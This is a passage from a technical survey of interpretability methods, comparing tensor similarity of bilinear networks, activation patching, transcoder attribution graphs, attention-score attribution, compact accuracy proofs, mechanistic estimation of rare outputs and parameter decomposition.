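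In the modular-addition test, a network with one bilinear layer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks often memorise the training examples long before they find a general solution, a delay known as grokking. Tensor similarity between checkpoints showed three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, the memorising network and the network with the final solution. The general solution represents numbers using waves of certain frequencies, and tensor similarity also tracked later changes in the frequencies the network used.

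All these networks have only one bilinear layer, so they test the comparison of tensors more than the composition of layers. The exception is a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on 3.9 billion tokens, and it has 2.9 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as the small GPT-2. To keep the model close to a polynomial, they normalise only once, before the unembedding, dividing the whole sequence by a single number calculated from the first token.

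Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several periods with sharp transitions between them. The other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens kept changing through most of training, which suggests at least some of the transitions are real. According to the online summary, nobody has yet investigated what the transitions correspond to.

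One of the other measures compared the model's outputs on Gaussian noise. If tensor similarity closely matched expected agreement on such noise, this measure should have shown the same transitions, but according to the summary it did not. The terms that the plain inner product leaves out may explain the difference. Sampling error could also explain it, since two layers of bilinear attention reach degree 25, and an average of such large powers depends heavily on a few extreme samples.

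### Gaussian inputs are not text

In the online discussion, one commenter worried that if a measure gives weight to all possible inputs, most of the difference between two large language models could come from their behaviour on random strings, which nobody cares about. The reply was that sensitivity to random strings is a feature, and that the definition allows a different metric, such as one based on the covariance of a chosen dataset.

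Whether a comparison should cover unusual inputs depends on its purpose. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats the faithfulness of an explanation as relative to a choice of inputs. Natural data test whether the explanation matches what the model ordinarily does, and data from interventions test whether it gets the causes right. Strange inputs matter when looking for a backdoor, because the trigger may be one of them, but not when checking whether two models treat English text alike.

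Gaussian noise is also further from text than random strings are. A token is either present or absent, so a channel g that marks the word "good" is always 0 or 1. This makes g and g² equal on every string, but they are different polynomials with a tensor similarity of 0, and their expected agreement on Gaussian noise is also 0. Two language models could therefore agree on every possible string and still have a tensor similarity of 0.

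A covariance matrix would only partly solve the problem. It records which pairs of channels tend to be active together, whereas the expected agreement of two polynomials of degree 25 depends on products of up to 50 channels. Using only the covariance amounts to replacing the text with Gaussian noise that has the same correlations. Estimating the covariance also requires data, and part of the appeal of a weights-only method is that it needs none. The reply is correct that the metric is a free choice, but nobody has shown that a metric that is practical to compute represents text well.

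### Detecting a change and explaining it

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it applies only to polynomial networks, which excludes most current models. They argue that such networks would be useful as test beds even if they never matched standard ones. They also acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate the detection of changes more thoroughly than their attribution to specific components. As a next step, they propose comparing individual paths through a deep network, in the manner of Elhage and colleagues.

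Riggs writes that he can't yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of the small GPT-2, so he can't offer such models as a safer alternative to ordinary ones. He is having trouble even with a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, despite the advantages of the architecture. He still thinks researchers should start with these models, arguing that anyone who can't solve a problem in the easier case has misunderstood something basic.

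Few people have tried so far. Riggs guessed that four or five were working full-time on interpreting tensor networks.

One project proposal from this line of work starts with an artificial language whose rules the researchers write themselves. In an early example, a two-layer model with bilinear attention learned that "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%, and these preferences are visible in the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices. The language also has four skip-trigram rules, such as "at" after "big" if "beach" came earlier. Two of these rules stand out as positive entries in the attention tables. The model implements the other two by multiplying a negative attention weight by a negative output, so they appear as negative entries, and a search for only large positive entries would miss them.

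## Comparison with methods that explain recorded runs

Ordinary transformers have no global tensor, and most researchers try to explain them from recorded runs. The frozen operator half belongs with these methods because it also needs a forward pass. One can compare the methods by what they require running, which architectures they apply to, what they compute exactly, whether they explain why attention goes to particular tokens, whether their explanations hold on other inputs, and how large a model they have been tried on.

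### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one text and saves an internal value, such as the output of one head at one token. They then run the network on a second text, replace the corresponding value with the saved one, and compute the later layers from it. If the answer changes, the replacement caused the change, because nothing else in the run was altered.

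Suppose that in the earlier sentiment score, s = 2g − 4ng, a head brings n, the signal for "not", to the word "good". On "not good" the score is −2. Patching in the head's output from "very good" sets n to 0 and raises the score to 2. The frozen map −2g, which holds n at 1, predicts no change because its coefficient for n is zero. The other frozen map, 2g − 4n, predicts the change correctly. Both maps are exact on "not good", so the recorded run can't show which to trust, but the patch can. A patch measures how the output changes when the head's output is replaced and the patterns, scales and gates change with it, whereas a coefficient in a frozen operator assigns a share of the output that the network produced.

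Patching is slow because every replacement needs its own run. Testing each of the small GPT-2's 144 heads at each of 128 tokens would take 18,432 runs for one pair of texts. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, but the estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed et al., 2023) compared them with real patches and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones.

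*RelP* (Jafari et al., 2025) reports that replacing the derivative with coefficients from relevance propagation gives better estimates. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the method leaves the forward pass unchanged, but its backward pass holds part of each activation function constant and splits the credit for each product equally among its factors.

Such coefficients, like the frozen operator's, give the wrong slope, but they can still predict the result of a patch because a patch is usually a large change. If a patch moves x from 3 to 0 in the function x², the frozen map 3x predicts the correct output, 0, while the tangent 6x − 9 predicts −9. A frozen gate φ(z)/z likewise gives the correct output at the recorded value, and also at zero if φ(0) = 0. Patches usually insert a value from another text rather than zero, so this is at most part of the explanation. The coefficients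 only predict the result of a patch, and someone still has to run the patch.

Interventions don't single out one explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could search it exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations per subnetwork.

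They also proposed two algorithms and looked for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate variables when they swapped values between runs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and together they could be placed in it in 159 ways. So patching, like the frozen operator, doesn't give a unique explanation, though for a different reason. Fewer explanations fit networks that had to learn several tasks at once, and nobody has shown how many fit a language model.

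### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

A patch shows that a value matters but not what it means. Single hidden units are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to write each recorded activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_i a_i f_i, with most of the a_i equal to zero

Each f_i is a sparse feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. The negation circuit in the bilinear language model used such features.

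A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, while a transcoder imitates a computation by predicting a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Feature i has an encoder vector e_i, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d_i, which it adds to the output.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and noted that the resulting circuits separate into two factors. At a single token, ignoring normalisation, the direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is a_s · (e_t · d_s), where the activity a_s comes from the run and the product e_t · d_s comes from the weights. A feed-forward layer's gates prevent this separation, and a transcoder restores it by replacing the layer with an approximation.

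### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this separation in *Circuit Tracing* to map the model's computation on one prompt. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

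To build the graph, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for the prompt. At every token and layer they also add an error term, equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's version. The effect of feature s on feature t is then

a_s · (e_tᵀ J d_s)

where J leads from the place where s writes to the place where t reads. (If s writes to several layers, one adds up these terms.) When computing J, they detach the feed-forward outputs along with the attention patterns and denominators. In a pre-normalised model, J is therefore a block of the product of the factors I + 𝒜ℒ₁ for the layers in between. In other words, it is the frozen operator of the network without its feed-forward layers.

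Attribution graphs and TensorLens treat attention, normalisation and skip connections identically. They differ in the feed-forward layers, where TensorLens freezes the gates and attribution graphs use features. Each feature's input is exactly the sum of the effects that lead to it, but the feature keeps its threshold, so lowering the input far enough switches it off, which can't happen with a frozen gate.

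Unlike the raw tensor, the graph uses a basis that people can read. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG". The frozen operator of the small GPT-2 would spread the same kind of information over large blocks of unlabelled numbers.

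Researchers can also use the graphs to choose patches. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one set of paths handles the last digit and others the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the last digit 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, so the tens digit stayed the same. They kept the attention patterns fixed in this test, so it would not have detected an effect that worked by changing those patterns.

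Transcoders reconstruct the model's computation with some error. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder left a normalised error of 21.7% with about 235 features active per token. Error terms make up the difference, so the graph matches the model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these terms are specific to one input, which means the exact match does not extend to other texts. In the graph for a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal to its source.

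Running the transcoders without error terms gives a better idea of how much they capture. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which makes agreement harder. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own prompts for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the prompts as well as the transcoders.

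### Weights between features on all inputs

The product e_t · d_s, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, doesn't depend on the prompt, so one could try to list these products for all pairs of features instead of building a graph for each prompt. This would analyse the replacement model using only its weights, though training the transcoder takes many recorded runs.

Most of the largest entries were hard to interpret. A model with a few thousand channels can't have millions of perpendicular directions, so nearly every feature overlaps with nearly every other. With two channels and three features pointing 120 degrees apart, each pair has an inner product of −½. If one feature is active only on baseball reports and another only on tax forms, the weight of −½ between them never has any effect. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference, and found them, for instance, among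 the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games.

One remedy is to multiply each weight V_st by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is an average over recorded text. If the baseball and tax features never occur together, the result is zero. More of the top connections then make sense, but the correction does more than remove interference. A weight of 0.01 with a factor of 20 ends up at 0.2, ahead of a weight of 0.5 with a factor of 0.1. It also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together, and the formula gives zero to a connection that matters.

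Restricting the inputs to two-digit addition worked better. Most connections among 2,931 features prominent on these inputs in the 18-layer model were readable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both promote numbers ending in 5. These weights cover only direct connections at one token. Connections between tokens also depend on attention patterns.

The fixed tensors of bilinear networks do not avoid the problem of interference, because they include every interaction the network could compute, even between features that never occur together in real text. The earlier objection to tensor similarity, about random strings, applies here to single weights.

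### Why a head attends where it does

Like the frozen operator, an attribution graph takes attention patterns as given. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt links the first "Sally" directly to the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token, which they consider the interesting part.

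Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in the missing step. Before the softmax, the score for a pair of tokens is a product of both vectors with the QK matrix R_h. If the attending token's vector is Σ a_i f_i and the other token's is Σ b_j f_j, then

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ R_h f_j)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction error. The coefficient in brackets comes from the weights and the dictionary, and the activities a_i and b_j come from the run. This is the QK table of Elhage and colleagues with features in place of vocabulary tokens, so it also works in deep layers. (Position encodings and normalisation modify the coefficients.) With a hundred active features at each token, one score has 10,000 terms, which the researchers sort by size.

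For the "Sally" prompt, the large terms include products of features for a name with features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where the relevant heads calculate their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the other heads' attention patterns were held fixed, perhaps because later heads otherwise compensate. Patching a single head can therefore make it look less important than it is.

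In another case, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow. It uses one group of heads whose scores rise when the colour fits the object and another whose scores rise when it doesn't. The product of the "yellow" and "banana" features raises the score in the first group and lowers it in the second, a kind of interaction that the frozen operator lacks. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the score calculation changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

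The method explains attention scores but not how the softmax weighs them against each other, which determined how much attention "keep" received in the earlier example. Because paths through attention layers multiply with depth, Kamath and colleagues placed sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer to keep each step short. Unlike with transcoders, effects through feed-forward layers are then no longer linear, even for a fixed prompt.

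Explaining individual scores also doesn't give a general rule for the head. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On each example, the large terms paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that did not appear in the separate explanations.

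They also tested a prediction about another head, which seemed to attend between places that don't belong together. In a text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an ordinary "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted each of the 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so the explanation correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. Many of the head's examples in ordinary text also didn't clearly fit the pattern.

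*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which a head compares tokens into a few low-rank parts that people can interpret. These parts may be a better way to present this information than long lists of products.

Side by side, the methods answer the six questions as follows:

| | Frozen operator | Activation patching | Attribution graph | Attention-score terms | Global bilinear tensor |
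|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one has to run | one forward pass | one run per replacement, plus the run that supplies the values | many texts to train the transcoders, then the prompt | many texts to train the dictionary, then the prompt | nothing |
| Architectures | standard transformers | any network | standard transformers | models whose scores multiply two token vectors | networks built from polynomial layers |
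| What is exact | output at one input | effect of the replacement in that run | output at one input, with error terms | score at one input, with error terms | output at every input |
| Explains attention's target | no | can test a proposed cause | no | the score, not the softmax | yes, for bilinear attention |
| Holds on other inputs | no guarantee | only where tested | no guarantee | coefficients carry over, feature activity doesn't | yes |
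| Largest model shown | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku, on features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.9 million parameters; single layers in a model of 335 million |

### The same outputs by a different computation

A transcoder can be accurate on all its training data and still work differently from the layer it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each channel, which takes two ReLU units per channel:

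|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

On varied data, a transcoder finds exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point p, which has 1 in the first three channels and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that detects p and outputs p. This uses one active feature instead of three, but the original layer contains no such feature.

With three channels, such a feature could compute p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), where p = (1,1,1). At p, it correctly outputs (1,1,1). If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original layer outputs (1.1, 1, 1), while the feature outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The outputs agree at p, but the original layer's Jacobian there is the identity matrix, while the feature's is full of ones. Olah therefore proposes penalising differences between the two Jacobians during training. In the toy model, the penalty removed the false feature almost completely, though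 he calls the work very preliminary.

The frozen operator avoids this particular mistake because it uses the layer's own units and gates. At p it is the identity matrix, so it also predicts (1.1, 1, 1). An operator can be exact at p and still make the mistake. The earlier rank-one matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx), which here is ppᵀ/3, is exact at p but is essentially Olah's false feature without its threshold.

In a full transformer, however, the frozen operator would also fail Olah's test, because its slope differs from the network's. It can't introduce a unit that the network lacks, but it can still mispredict the effect of a change.

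The global tensor of a bilinear network passes this test because it contains the coefficients of the network's own function. If the network had memorised p, the tensor would correctly include it. The concern still applies when someone trains a bilinear network to stand in for an ordinary one, as Pearce and colleagues did for the image-labelling puzzle, because the original may have computed its labels differently.

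### How faithful current transcoders are

For real language models, Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changing feature activity in the frozen replacement and in the model itself. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in size. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which features to test but a poor way to predict how much the model will change.

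Cross-layer transcoders may also introduce their own error. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, studied a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism and found that these transcoders can turn a computation with several successive steps into a sum of single steps. Graphs built from these transcoders are easier to read because their paths are shorter, but those paths may leave out real steps.

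In the newest test, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski applied Olah's criterion to trained models. They measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and of the feed-forward layers they imitate. It was about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B; in the three-channel example above, it would be 0.58. A similarity of 0.3 is low, although Olah doesn't expect a perfect match even from a good transcoder, because he regards part of the Jacobian as a side effect of features sharing units.

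Nearly all of that agreement came from features that closely copy a single hidden unit of the original layer. The agreement stayed at 0.3 with only these features and fell to about 0.05 with only the others. The copies account for more than half of all feature activity in the late layers of the Gemma models. They are also more reproducible than the other features. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random starts, shared only about 22,000 features, and nearly half of those were copies of hidden units.

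Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried using the hidden units directly. They kept only the most active ones at each token and trained one linear map to correct the output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. At their highest activations, the hidden units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features.

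This weakens the case against the raw tensor. The feed-forward part of a frozen operator, M₂ᵀ diag(g_i) M₁ᵀ, is already a sum over hidden units, with no reconstruction error. If the most active units are interpretable, one could label the terms of that sum directly, without training a dictionary. Dictionaries are still better for narrow concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while the figure for hidden units was close to zero. Single units are also harder to interpret at lower activations.

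The Jacobian test covers only small changes, so it gives little evidence about large interventions. The main experiments also used dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, in which every hidden unit is available for every token. Most of the largest open models now use mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward units, and the researchers have only preliminary results for these models.

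## Comparison with other methods that start from the weights

Researchers use compact proofs, mechanistic estimation and parameter decomposition to study how ordinary networks, with softmax or ReLU, behave over many inputs at once. All three methods start from the weights. The first two make an assumption instead of running the network, while parameter decomposition still needs data.

| Method | What it yields | What replaces running the model on many inputs | Largest model so far |
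|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | a guaranteed minimum accuracy | worst-case bounds on everything unexplained | one attention layer, about 8,000 parameters |
| Mechanistic estimation | an estimate of the average output | a formula for the input distribution | untrained MLPs, 256 units wide, up to 12 hidden layers |
| Parameter decomposition | simple parts that make up the weights | nothing, since training on data selects the parts | all layers of GPT-2 small; single matrices in a model with 8 billion parameters |

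### Proving a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, 32 channels, and no feed-forward layer or normalisation. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences proves its accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter calculations on the weights that give a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

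The analysis began with the model's QK table, its OV table and the table for the direct path. The largest singular value of the QK table is about 600 times the next one, so the table is nearly rank one. Whatever the last number in the sequence, a number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in its value, so it gets about e¹·²⁴ ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The OV table mostly copies, with diagonal entries about 22 higher than the others on average. The model finds the maximum by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it.

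A proof based on this description has to show that the correct answer scores higher than every wrong answer. The margin over a given wrong answer is an attention-weighted average of what each number contributes through the OV table, plus a term from the direct path. Multiplying this margin by the softmax denominator, which is positive, gives a sum with a separate term for each number (ignoring position, which hardly matters in these models). The sum for the sequence (50, 30, 40, 20) is then exactly halfway between the sums for (50, 30, 30, 20) and (50, 40, 40, 20). If the model answers both of those correctly, it must also answer (50, 30, 40, 20) correctly.

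The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. This reduces the computation from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵ operations, and the proof certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%. The remaining gap to 99.92% consists of sequences that the model may well answer correctly, although the proof doesn't establish that it does.

Proofs that are shorter still can't go through every combination of three numbers, so they have to assume the worst about more of the computation:

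| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid all combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a low-rank approximation of the QK table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Avoid combinations of three, with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The loss of accuracy comes from close cases, such as a sequence containing 50 and three copies of 49. With the average values above, 50 gets 53% of the attention and the copies share 47%, so the OV table puts 50 ahead of 49 by only about 1.5. Entries of the direct-path table average about 2.5 in size, so they can outweigh that lead. A proof that uses the entries for the actual last number may still succeed, but one that assumes the worst possible last number must count the sequence as an error.

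The last row of the table differs from the third in one step. When two terms of a sum depend on the same number, minimising them separately lets that number take a different value in each. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this error by moving the average of one term into the other, so that what remains of the first term barely varies. They knew where to do this because they had already worked out which parts of the model vary little. Using this knowledge doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

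Among proofs of the same type, certified accuracy also tended to be higher for models whose QK table was closer to rank one. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41% of the variance between models. This is moderate evidence that the tightness of a bound measures how well an explanation fits the model.

The main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors. Approximating the finished QK table with a low-rank matrix loses little accuracy, but when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices multiplied to form it, the bound became useless. The actual errors largely cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless someone can explain why it can't occur. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up,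 which would make it especially difficult to prove useful bounds for deep networks.

They checked the method on 604 other models with sequences of different lengths, and left feed-forward layers and normalisation to later work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of a network, and lists Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025) as follow-ups.

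A bilinear network has no softmax to bound, and its coefficients are exact. Exact coefficients alone don't guarantee anything about the network's accuracy, because that also requires knowing how large the polynomial can get. For a single bilinear layer with interaction matrix Q, an input x of length r gives an output xᵀQx between r² times the smallest eigenvalue of Q and r² times the largest. The function x₁x₂ has eigenvalues −½ and ½, so its output stays within ±12.5 for every input of length 5. Finding the extremes of higher-degree polynomials is hard in general, so bounds are still needed when several layers are composed into a global tensor.

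### Estimating an average without drawing samples

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up certainty and estimating how the errors typically behave. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has taken this approach. In 2025 it reorganised its research around the goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*, of learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling can reveal. This goal is based on the conjecture, stated in *Low probability estimation*, that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as sampling can.

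The interest in rare outputs comes from safety concerns. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Sampling works poorly for this because a sufficiently rare event will probably not appear in the sample.

The main results so far come from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study MLPs with independent random weights, and use the weights of a given network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs.

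Wu and colleagues describe the input distribution by its cumulants and pass these through the layers. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. A weight matrix W turns means μ and covariances Σ into Wμ and WΣWᵀ. Wu and colleagues expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables, and keep only the leading terms.

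For example, if a hidden unit receives z = 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, then z has mean 0 and standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5, and the average of ReLU(z) is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. This calculation needs no inputs, while an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.29.

The calculation is exact here because z is Gaussian. ReLU(z) is not Gaussian, since it is never negative, so the method is approximate from the second hidden layer on. In a wide random network, each unit's input is a sum of many weakly dependent values, so it is nearly Gaussian and the error is small. Tracking higher-order cumulants reduces the error further but takes more computation.

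In a wide network, the covariance between two different units is small, so later terms of the expansion quickly become negligible. Those terms still matter for a unit's variance, which isn't small, and a version of the algorithm that didn't correct for this had errors that didn't shrink as the network got wider. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the basic algorithm dates from 2022, and details like this correction made it competitive.

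Wu and colleagues compare the method with sampling by giving both the same budget of arithmetic operations. In ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that track cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. They also prove that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the method outperforms sampling if the network is wide enough. To reach a small error ε in a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the method takes time proportional to n/ε².

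In the rare-event test, a threshold replaced the final ReLU, so the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. For networks with a width of 256, the available computation was enough for 5,695 samples. The method's error stayed below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. An event that rare would appear in only about one in a hundred sets of 5,695 samples, so sampling would nearly always estimate zero.

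Operation counts make the method look somewhat faster than it is, because the current code spends most of its running time on steps that contribute little to the count. Wu and colleagues expect that better software could fix this.

A more serious limit is that the networks are untrained. Training creates relationships between the weights, so the assumption that they act like independent random numbers fails. This may be why Wu and colleagues found that training with their estimates was slightly less efficient than ordinary training when they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. For trained networks, they propose separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, which they expect will require the network's training history. The method also requires a formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for text.

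### Exact averages in polynomial networks

Polynomial networks avoid the problem with trained weights. For any weights, the average of a bilinear layer's output xᵀQx is exactly tr(Q) over standard Gaussian noise and tr(QΣ) over noise with covariance Σ.

For one layer, even the probabilities of rare outputs depend only on the eigenvalues λ_i of Q. Writing x in terms of the eigenvectors of Q turns the output into Σ λ_i z_i², where the z_i are independent standard normal variables. Standard numerical methods can compute the distribution of such a sum.

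The Gaussian identity used for tensor similarity also gives the average for two layers, because the second layer multiplies pairs of quadratic outputs from the first. If the first layer computes x₁² and x₂² and the second multiplies them, the average is 2 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1.

An exact Gaussian average is a sum over all ways of pairing up the copies of the input. There are 3 pairings for two bilinear layers, 105 for three and about 2 million for four. Many pairings give the same value, but the work still grows quickly with depth. Cumulant propagation limits this work by dropping the higher-order statistics, and it could do the same for a deep polynomial network. The method's expansion of the activation function would then have finitely many terms, so the only error would come from the dropped statistics. The size of that error for trained weights is unknown.

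### Splitting the weights into parts

An average output says little about how a network computes it. Parameter decomposition aims at the computation itself, by writing every weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads the direction v_c from its input and writes the direction u_c. There may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

A matrix has many such decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one to use, because which is simpler depends on the inputs. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of a part that copies channel 1 and a part that copies channel 2. It is also the sum of a part that copies the direction (1,1) and a part that copies the direction (1,−1). If every input lies along one of the two channels, the first decomposition needs only one part per input and the second needs both. The reverse is true if every input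 lies along (1,1) or (1,−1).

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trains a set of parts to add up to the original network's weights. For every input, a small network predicts the importance of each part as a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays the same, while a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. The modified weights must give nearly the same output as the original network whichever random numbers are drawn. A penalty on importance makes the method use as few parts as possible for each input.

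Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms. One network compresses five inputs, only a few of which are active at a time, into two channels. A singular value decomposition of its 2 × 5 weight matrix gives at most two directions, but the method found five parts, one for each input. When they inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix between the two channels and the output, the method found only two parts in that matrix, because almost every input uses all of it.

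The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer can be computed without data, but they are perpendicular, so two channels can never yield more than two of them. Parameter decomposition can separate five overlapping directions in two channels because it uses data to identify which ones occur together.

### From toy networks to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a successor of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides changing the unimportant parts at random, the new version searches for the combination of changes to them that harms the output most. This guards against treating parts as unimportant because they cancel each other. If one part raises a score and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both has no effect, but removing only one does, so both should count as important.

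They split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 are important at each token. Many parts of the attention matrices span several heads. In one case, a query part active on linking verbs such as "is" combines with a key part to detect "it" followed by such a verb. As in a QK table, the weights determine the strength of this combination, but it is between learned parts instead of tokens.

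How much of the model the parts capture depends on the test:

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All parts | 2.72 |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the selected parts leave out a good deal. The search for harmful combinations also succeeds if it runs long enough. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the original and changed output distributions was 0.83 (it is 0 for identical distributions). After 160 steps it was 25, and the model's predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to the search would not be desirable, but the result means that some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal.

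The parts reconstructed the model better than transcoders did for the same number of active elements. They no longer did better when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders then overfitted more to whichever objective was used.

The online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report much less encouraging results on larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one from another part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

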